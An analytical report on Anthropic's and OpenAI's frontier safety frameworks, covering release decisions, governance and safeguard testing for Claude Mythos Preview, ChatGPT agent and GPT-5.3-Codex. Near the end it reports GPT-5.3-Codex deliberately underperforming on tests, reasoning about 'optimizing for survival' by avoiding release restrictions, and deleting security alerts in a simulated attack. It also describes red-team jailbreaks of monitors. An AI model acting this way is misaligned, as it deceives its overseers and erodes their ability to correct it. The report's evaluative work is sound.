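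Some readers concluded that the policy had failed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* thought this too pessimistic and suggested that Anthropic had seen a specific threat outside its policy's scope. The policy does concentrate on the most extreme harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic may have thought that even very damaging cyberattacks fell short of that. But this argument is about the policy's purpose, and it doesn't give the public assurance that Anthropic would restrict the next model with similar abilities.

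Anthropic held back voluntarily, and it had confirmed in version 3.1 of the policy, five days before the announcement, that it was free to do so.

### How far the testing shaped the decision

There is good evidence that the assessment informed the decision, even though the policy did not. Anthropic wrote that it chose a limited release because of its findings about the model's cyber abilities. Cheng and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's tests, called the model's skill at building exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the careful rollout.

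Carlini and colleagues expect that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will be able to fix flaws before releasing software. In the short term, attackers could gain more if AI companies release models carelessly. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. Giving the model to the people who maintain important software would let them start fixing flaws before others had a similar tool.

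This affected access more than the Capability Report for Claude Opus 4 did. The policy required stronger protections for Opus 4, but Anthropic still put the model on general sale. Most customers got no access to Mythos Preview, even though the policy required nothing in cybersecurity. Evidence about what a model can do may matter a great deal even without a threshold, if the people in charge find it alarming enough.

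Discretion also had a practical advantage. Most existing tests had become too easy for the model, so a threshold tied a year earlier to scores on them might have been useless for judging how much further the danger had risen. Staff learned more by asking the model to attack real software.

But the case for discretion depends on trusting the company's account of its motives. Anthropic said it had restricted the model "largely" because of its cyber abilities and described exploit-building as only "one of" the main motivations, so it may have had other reasons it did not give. A company that restricts a model because its leaders are worried can also release the next one because they are less worried, or because a competitor has caught up. With a threshold, Anthropic would at least have had to explain publicly why it had changed its mind.

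### What changed before the wider release

In April Anthropic said it eventually wanted all its users to have models as strong as Mythos Preview. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers, and it planned to test these on a less risky Opus model. In models for general sale, it expected to block clearly prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk ones such as writing exploits. By late May it had set up a Cyber Verification Program, so that security professionals could apply to do legitimate work that the new safeguards would otherwise block.

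On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026). Later in the year it released a stronger model in two forms. The system card describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted, available only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

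The difference was that Anthropic now had safeguards it was willing to rely on for the general public. It had not decided that such models were harmless, since it described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. In practice, Anthropic followed the logic of an if-then commitment by holding back general release of a model with a dangerous ability until it had protections. But it had never written down how good those protections had to be. That matters because classifiers can fail unnoticed, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers shows.

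On 6 October Anthropic expanded the verification programme to three tiers of access, all of which included the newer Mythos 5.1. Security teams could apply for the tier that suited their work, and members of Project Glasswing would move to the Specialized Access tier. Any qualifying professional could now apply to use Mythos 5.1, whereas Mythos Preview had first been available to a few dozen chosen organisations.

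Competition had also reduced what Anthropic could achieve by restricting access. In November 2025 the British AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. In May Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, in which case the restriction could only give defenders some extra time.

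### Risks from internal use

Restricting customers' access did not reduce the risks of using the model inside Anthropic. The policy's sabotage threshold covers these risks. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic expected this threshold to apply first to systems used heavily at major AI companies, as Mythos Preview was. According to Anthropic, staff used the model widely for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the risk assessment.

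Keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The worst incidents that Anthropic disclosed in April involved early versions that its own staff were testing or using, and restricting which customers could buy the finished model would not have prevented them.

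## OpenAI's April 2025 framework: reports to an advisory group, decisions by the leadership

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it had no threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI already did. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also introduced OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports. In a footnote, OpenAI notes the parallel with Anthropic's October 2024 policy and gives it as an example of how other companies' frameworks had informed its own.

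OpenAI was still applying version 2 on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met one of the thresholds. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had promised to revise the framework because it needed a broader approach.

### Three dangers and two thresholds

OpenAI tests every covered release for a danger only if that danger meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and staff must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be something people could not already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must also take effect at once or be impossible to remedy.

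| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training to create a known threat | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or running new kinds of attack from a general goal |
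| AI self-improvement | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, though the specific guideline for AI self-improvement covers only stronger security. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt work on any such model until it had specified those safeguards.

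The definitions are imprecise. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High level for biology could mean helping one beginner in 10,000 or helping all of them.

The framework lists five more abilities for research, including acting alone over long periods and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. OpenAI promises to study these but does not promise to test for them at each release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a risk can exist before anyone can measure it, and suggested making a cautious qualitative judgement until someone can. That would fit the rest of the framework, since OpenAI relies on judgement even for the dangers it can measure.

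### From automated tests to a Capabilities Report

The procedure applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, any AI agent that substantially extends what AI can do (even if only staff use it), and a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

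A change in how OpenAI offers an existing model can also trigger the procedure. If the company published a model's weights, for example, the earlier reports would no longer apply, because they were based on OpenAI controlling access. This rule is sensible because a finding that a model is safe to release holds only for particular conditions of release. But OpenAI has no numerical trigger like Anthropic's former one, a fourfold rise in effective compute, so someone has to judge whether a model might reach a threshold.

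OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It wanted tests it could repeat quickly because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. Staff try to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model by using its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests should also account for attackers fine-tuning the model.

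The Capabilities Report contains the scores and any observations that affect how to interpret them. The framework doesn't specify who writes this report or the Safeguards Report, and it doesn't require anyone to sign either one. The 2023 version at least made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for a monthly report on risks.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which has three main options. It can determine that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.

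Suppose the indicative threshold on a biology test is 60% and a model scores 65%. The advisory group also considers other evidence, such as whether the test was any good, so it could still decide either way. It might first ask biologists to question the model for a week. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's 2024 rule that doubt counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI did write in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. That statement does not oblige the company to do so again.

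The framework also has a related gap in how it treats test scores. OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. But a company that wants to declare a model safe needs an upper bound. Stein-Perlman suggested adding a margin to the scores to allow for later improvements. The 2025 framework does not mention such a margin, and the 2026 document refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size.

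### What goes into a Safeguards Report

OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before the group has made a determination. Staff identify the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. The Safeguards Report should then contain:

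- the ways in which severe harm could happen, each matched with safeguards and security controls
- details of how well the safeguards work
- an assessment of the remaining risk
- any notable limitations of this information

For misuse, staff can argue that attackers cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each route to harm needs at least one of these arguments. The evidence might include how much effort expert testers needed to break through the safeguards, how quickly the company fixed known jailbreaks, or how many accounts a tester could create without detection. OpenAI offers these as illustrations and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. It lists separate arguments for harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

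The Safety Advisory Group reads the Safeguards Report together with the Capabilities Report. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends deployment. It can also ask for further tests of the safeguards. If it finds them inadequate, it recommends stronger ones or different conditions of release, such as giving fewer customers access. The framework does not list abandoning the release as a possible recommendation. Under the framework, the group should also "strive" for recommendations that reduce the risk with as little disruption as possible.

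Stein-Perlman argued that the central standard is nearly empty, because "sufficiently minimize the risk" would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability and does not specify how confident the company must be. The requirement to choose a passing result for each safeguard partly answers this objection, since a target such as fixing every known jailbreak within two days would give the advisory group something definite to check. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the targets or to set them before testing starts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard met its original target or passed because OpenAI changed the target.

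OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it has already built and tested. The first Safeguards Report on a danger therefore matters more than later ones. An error in it could carry over to a series of models, and a later model that the report seems to cover may not go through the procedure at all.

### Who holds the power

The framework defines OpenAI's leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses. The leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes any final decisions needed for the group. The leadership also provides the resources for the safety work and makes every final decision about a release, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can reject the group's recommendations.

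As in 2023, the leadership can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", which suggests that the rule is meant to stop a slow committee from delaying a decision. That would be reasonable in an emergency, but the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks and does not limit the leadership's power to such cases.

The board of directors is the only check on the leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic in 2024, does not promise to send its board the reports before going ahead. If the board learns of a problem after a release, it can withdraw the product, but this won't undo any help the product has already given users.

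The board's position was better in some respects in 2023, when OpenAI promised that the board would get the relevant documents without having to ask and that the leadership would consult it on appointments to the group. Version 2 contains neither promise. It gives the committee "visibility into processes", which could mean much the same thing or much less.

Mowshowitz wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto. Mowshowitz concluded that the framework instead leaves releases up to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and doubted that the board's power would matter much in practice. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

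The advisory group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The leadership then decides, though the board can reverse its decisions. At Anthropic, changes to the policy require the board's approval. OpenAI's 2026 document refers readers to version 2 for details of how the company governs releases, so the division of power had not changed by then, although the committee now belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

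### Internal records, staff summaries and public findings

OpenAI promises to document internally the relevant reports to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to document the leadership's reasons for overruling the group. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap for the models it covers, because OpenAI now has to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion.

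Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. In 2023, OpenAI intended to make the reports and decisions themselves visible within the company, with redactions where necessary. Employees now have to know that a report exists before they can ask for a summary.

The public gets even less information. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to release information about the scope of testing, the results for each of the three tracked dangers, and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is above the High threshold, the company also describes the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this, for example to protect intellectual property.

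OpenAI does not promise to publish the two reports. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, promised only "findings", although The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* said that both reports would come out with each new model. The company also does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so a reader of a system card may be unable to tell whether the leadership followed it.

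### What replaced the 2023 scorecard

OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as a new name for its old scorecard. The Safeguards Report was the larger change because it replaced the scorecard's second grade. OpenAI had produced that grade by re-running the capability tests with the model's protections switched on.

This method measures only how a model responds to people who do not try very hard to get around its safeguards, and they are not the main worry. For example, an unprotected model might answer 70 of 100 dangerous questions asked in the ordinary way, while the protected version answers two. An attacker with a good jailbreak might still get all 70 answers from the protected version.

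Version 2 calls this approach "flawed" and requires staff to assess each safeguard separately. Stein-Perlman, who criticised much else in the document, agreed that the old method was inadequate and that the new one avoids the problem. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day as version 2, still described a scorecard of risk after protections.

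| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Condition for release | "Medium" or below with protections on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Regular report | Monthly, by the Preparedness team | For each covered deployment, no author named |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and protections | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available |
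| Emergency drills | At least once a year | Lower priority than continuous attacks on the safeguards |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Handled under other company policies |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | On the research list |

OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because it had not used them in its operations. Mowshowitz regretted losing them because they had let readers follow a model's progress towards danger. With only two thresholds, the public may learn that a model is below High but not how far below.

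Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes. None of its twelve entries mentions the weaker promise on audits or that the board no longer receives documents automatically. OpenAI presents the list as key changes rather than a complete record, but both omitted changes affect who can check the company's work. Stein-Perlman found the new wording on audits weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

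### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

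Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, also because one company's restraint achieves little alone. But Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless competitor's.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a competitor released an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, the clause would let OpenAI drop to 4 but not to 3. If the competitor had adopted the same clause, it could not then cite OpenAI's change to justify going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The company with the weakest safeguards therefore determines how far the others can drop, but companies that follow the clause do not cause each other to keep lowering their safeguards.

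No such scale exists, and each company could claim to be the more careful one. Mowshowitz proposed a stricter test, in which a trusted third party would confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the competitor's and that its protections include all of the competitor's and more. He also wanted OpenAI to name the competitor, and worried that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse even when the competitor's model was well behind its own. Stein-Perlman liked the clause overall, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but did not trust OpenAI to keep its protections ahead of the competitor's.

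OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their protections. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this ordinary assessment, though OpenAI may intend them to apply. As the framework is written, the group could accept weaker safeguards because a dangerous model is already on the market, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to announce this.

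### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic criticism of version 2, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology and concerns the actions an object makes possible for its users. In the form they chose, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action. Users can work around everything except a demand or a refusal. For instance, a sign asking drivers to slow down is a request, and a locked gate is a refusal.

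Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's clauses into these types for the leadership, the advisory group and the board committee. They also compared the risks it covers with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks from the research literature. They concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of risks and demands them for none, that it encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous abilities, and that it allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models.

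The finding on coverage is an accurate count but not very informative, because the repository includes toxic content, job losses and environmental damage, whereas OpenAI limited this framework to sudden or irreversible harm on a very large scale. As Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, the company tests for some other problems, such as bias and false answers, outside the framework. The criticism is stronger where a missing danger could be severe. They mention autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, neither of which the framework tracks.

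The framework's wording is often mandatory. Every covered model "undergoes" the automated tests, and High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release. Coggins and colleagues claim that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. They also read the filibuster clause as permission to skip the tests, but it only lets the leadership make decisions without the advisory group.

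Their stronger argument is that the leadership controls the resources for testing and the membership of the group. A chief executive who wanted weak tests could give the testers too little time or money.

The claim about "medium" models is the weakest of the three. The only clause cited for it is OpenAI's explanation that it had removed the two lower levels because it did not use them. In the study's own terms, leaving out a level "allows" the release of such models but does not "encourage" it. OpenAI had also permitted these releases since 2023, and the example given, o1, came out under the old version. The change made medium abilities less visible to the public but did not loosen the rule for releasing models that have them.

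The claim about the chief executive is largely correct. The framework requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before release, but the advisory group only recommends a finding on whether they are sufficient, and the leadership can reject it. A chief executive who disagreed with the group could therefore declare the safeguards sufficient and release the model without breaking the rule. The board could still intervene, but the framework does not require it to review any particular release.

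Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive has more freedom if competitors release dangerous models. They quote the three conditions in an endnote but leave them out of their main finding, which makes the competitor clause look more permissive than it is. Their recommendation that decisions should depend less on one person does not rely on that point. OpenAI could follow it with a small change to the text, such as requiring the board's approval whenever the leadership overrules the group.

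## Two OpenAI findings of High capability: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, the first time it had treated a release as High under its April 2025 framework. Its first High finding in cybersecurity, for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, started a public dispute over whether the company had broken its own rules.

### A finding below High: o3 and o4-mini

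OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after it updated the framework. OpenAI (2025) reported in the models' system card that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked dangers. OpenAI therefore did not need a Safeguards Report.

In biology, OpenAI judged that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory work, both models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but neither beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI did not publish the score that would have indicated High capability, so readers could not tell how close the models were to it.

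The cybersecurity finding was easier to defend. Neither model could complete either of two simulated network attacks unless testers supplied part of the code.

OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical risks even though the models were below High. Testers had flagged 309 unsafe conversations in about 1,000 hours of red-teaming, and the monitor missed four of them in a simulation. The simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after being blocked. For models below High, the framework did not require anyone to show that the monitor was good enough.

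### ChatGPT agent: High in biology as a precaution

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. The advisory group recommended treating it as High capability for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI did so.

OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this. Automated tests showed little change since o3. A version that almost never refused requests did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It scored highest on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert.

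OpenAI changed the finding because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of minor improvements could take a model over it without any single release looking like a big step. Anthropic had noticed the same problem when it compared Claude Opus 4 only with its predecessor.

Outside experts found clearer signs of progress. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very difficult questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists then questioned ChatGPT agent for about ten hours and found that it could draw on obscure publications and handle several stages of a project in one request. SecureBio's results may understate ChatGPT agent's ability, because the product apparently changed during testing and began to answer after only a few seconds of reasoning.

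OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the product. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Another group of experts tested for the Critical level and found that the product did not significantly help with designing new threats.

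This evidence gave reason to doubt that the product was below High, but it did not prove that the product had reached High. OpenAI chose to be cautious, though its framework did not require it to. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought releasing the product without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

### Testing the protections on ChatGPT agent

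Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flagged content related to biology, and a reasoning model then decided whether the user could safely see it. Staff could ban users who sought dangerous material, and a response team would fix new jailbreaks.

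The British AI Security Institute ran the most demanding outside test. OpenAI gave it the monitor's written reasoning and the text of the company's policy, which ordinary attackers would not have. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing.

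FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three ways past some but not all of its defences. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

OpenAI's own testers, 16 people with relevant doctorates, made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal danger thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not publish the thresholds or how many of the 16 submissions it decided were allowed, so outsiders cannot tell how many real failures the testers found.

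Another trial measured how much ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped people without a background in biology. Participants took hour-long quizzes on making either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use ordinary search tools for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large benefit, so it could have missed a smaller one.

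The advisory group read the internal Safeguards Report and found the protections sufficient. OpenAI published what it called a public summary of that report in the system card, leaving out details that could help attackers. It also published test results and its reasons for the High finding, but no separate Capabilities Report.

OpenAI's account of its security was much less detailed. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the week after the launch, pointed out that OpenAI had not stated whether it met its own High standard for security and had published nothing about misalignment. It also noted that the framework was ambiguous about which abilities require safeguards against misalignment, an ambiguity that became important seven months later.

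The High finding determined which protections ChatGPT agent needed, but there is no sign that it delayed the launch. OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year. It planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers. In August, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary High rating in biology.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman went further on social media, calling it the first OpenAI model that "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).

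OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the finding with three tests, each for a skill that OpenAI had found in every severe cyberattack it studied. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Finding and exploiting known types of flaw in web applications | 87% | 90% |
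| Simulated network attacks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The advisory group and OpenAI's leadership had decided that earlier models were below High. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough, and OpenAI measured consistency with the web application test. If that was the test the older model failed, the pass mark, which OpenAI did not publish, was between 87% and 90%.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved more in the simulated attacks. In one, it worked out by itself that a server was running altered software, found a copy of that software, analysed it and used what it learned to take over the server. Earlier models had needed the relevant memory addresses in advance. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that testers had left exposed by mistake, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts.

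OpenAI cautioned that passing all three tests was necessary for a High finding but not sufficient. The simulated networks had fewer defences than real ones, and the model still failed the hardest scenarios. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, described High as "a conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation* and reported that the model completed none of its realistic multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI therefore took a sensible precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent.

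### Known jailbreaks at release

The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex followed the same design as those for ChatGPT agent but allowed more defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords. By default, any logged-in user could use its more advanced cyber abilities under monitoring. Frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

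| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material the monitor caught in hard examples | 84% | 78% of requests, 89% of answers |
| Share of the monitor's alarms that were correct | 65% | 37% for requests, 24% for answers |
| Universal jailbreaks found | Seven by the British institute | Six by OpenAI's testers, one by the British institute |
| What OpenAI did about them | Patched all seven | Planned to fix its testers' six later |

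The examples differed between the two models, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's decisions about known jailbreaks differed more clearly. For GPT-5.3-Codex, its testers spent 1,375 hours searching and found six complete jailbreaks, or about one every 230 hours. OpenAI judged that these were no reason to hold back the model, because the monitor was hard to get past and was only one layer of protection.

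That average is misleading because, as OpenAI noticed, more skilled groups succeeded faster. The British institute needed only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single message. With up to 200 attempts at each task, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of them. An ordinary user making that many attempts might lose their account first, so OpenAI's other safeguards still matter. But OpenAI's threat model concerned organised, persistent attackers, who are most likely to have the necessary skill and spare accounts.

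The advisory group nevertheless found the cyber safeguards sufficient, based on an internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI again summarised publicly. OpenAI did not publish the group's separate recommendation on whether to treat the model as High.

OpenAI changed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex somewhat more than it had changed ChatGPT agent's. Fortune reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other companies build products on a model. OpenAI also sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. The public could still use GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding products on the first day.

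### The missing misalignment safeguards report

A misalignment safeguards report would have to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework lists several possible arguments for this, such as that the model cannot act alone for long enough, or that human and automated oversight would reliably stop it.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. Three parts of the framework are relevant to the accusation.

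| Part of the framework | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, description of the risk | High, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | A model that gets past OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its protection against all other risks |
| Cybersecurity, safeguards | High | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Long-range autonomy, potential response | "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" | "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" |

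Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms at the High level. OpenAI replied that a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it has both this ability and High cyber capability, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had already explained this in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

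OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitoring took place after the model had acted, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use, so its defence depended on the requirement not applying.

### Which reading the text supports

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it must write a misalignment report only when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in some tracked danger. The framework lists this requirement as a potential response to long-range autonomy, alongside responses to other abilities that OpenAI was still researching. Some of those responses, such as promoting self-replication to a tracked danger, make sense only after a model has shown the ability.

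On the literal reading, a High rating in any tracked danger would be enough to require a misalignment report, so OpenAI would also have needed one for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It published none, so either it had never understood the clause that way or it had been breaking the rule since its first High finding. The Midas Project's accusation concerned only the later model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's position is much weaker on the cybersecurity safeguards. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the risk, but it requires safeguards against misalignment for any model that has High cybersecurity capability and is in large-scale internal use, with no further condition.

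The list of acceptable arguments for meeting the misalignment standard also counts against OpenAI, because it includes showing that the model lacks autonomous capability. There would be little reason to include this argument if models without that capability were exempt from the start. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy and submit that argument to the advisory group's review of safeguards.

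The text therefore supports the Midas Project on the need for safeguards, but the group's accusation needs one correction. The cybersecurity rule applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so any breach would have come from how staff used the model, not from its public release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article by Gallagher, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view.

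### Whether the model could act alone

Writing the report would have been difficult because OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks without human help.

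The test results supported both sides. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still weak at long-term planning, and the model failed every multi-stage scenario, which is fairly direct evidence that it could not run a major cyberattack alone. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

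Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions in subjects such as biology, and in some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. It also scored 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of harm.

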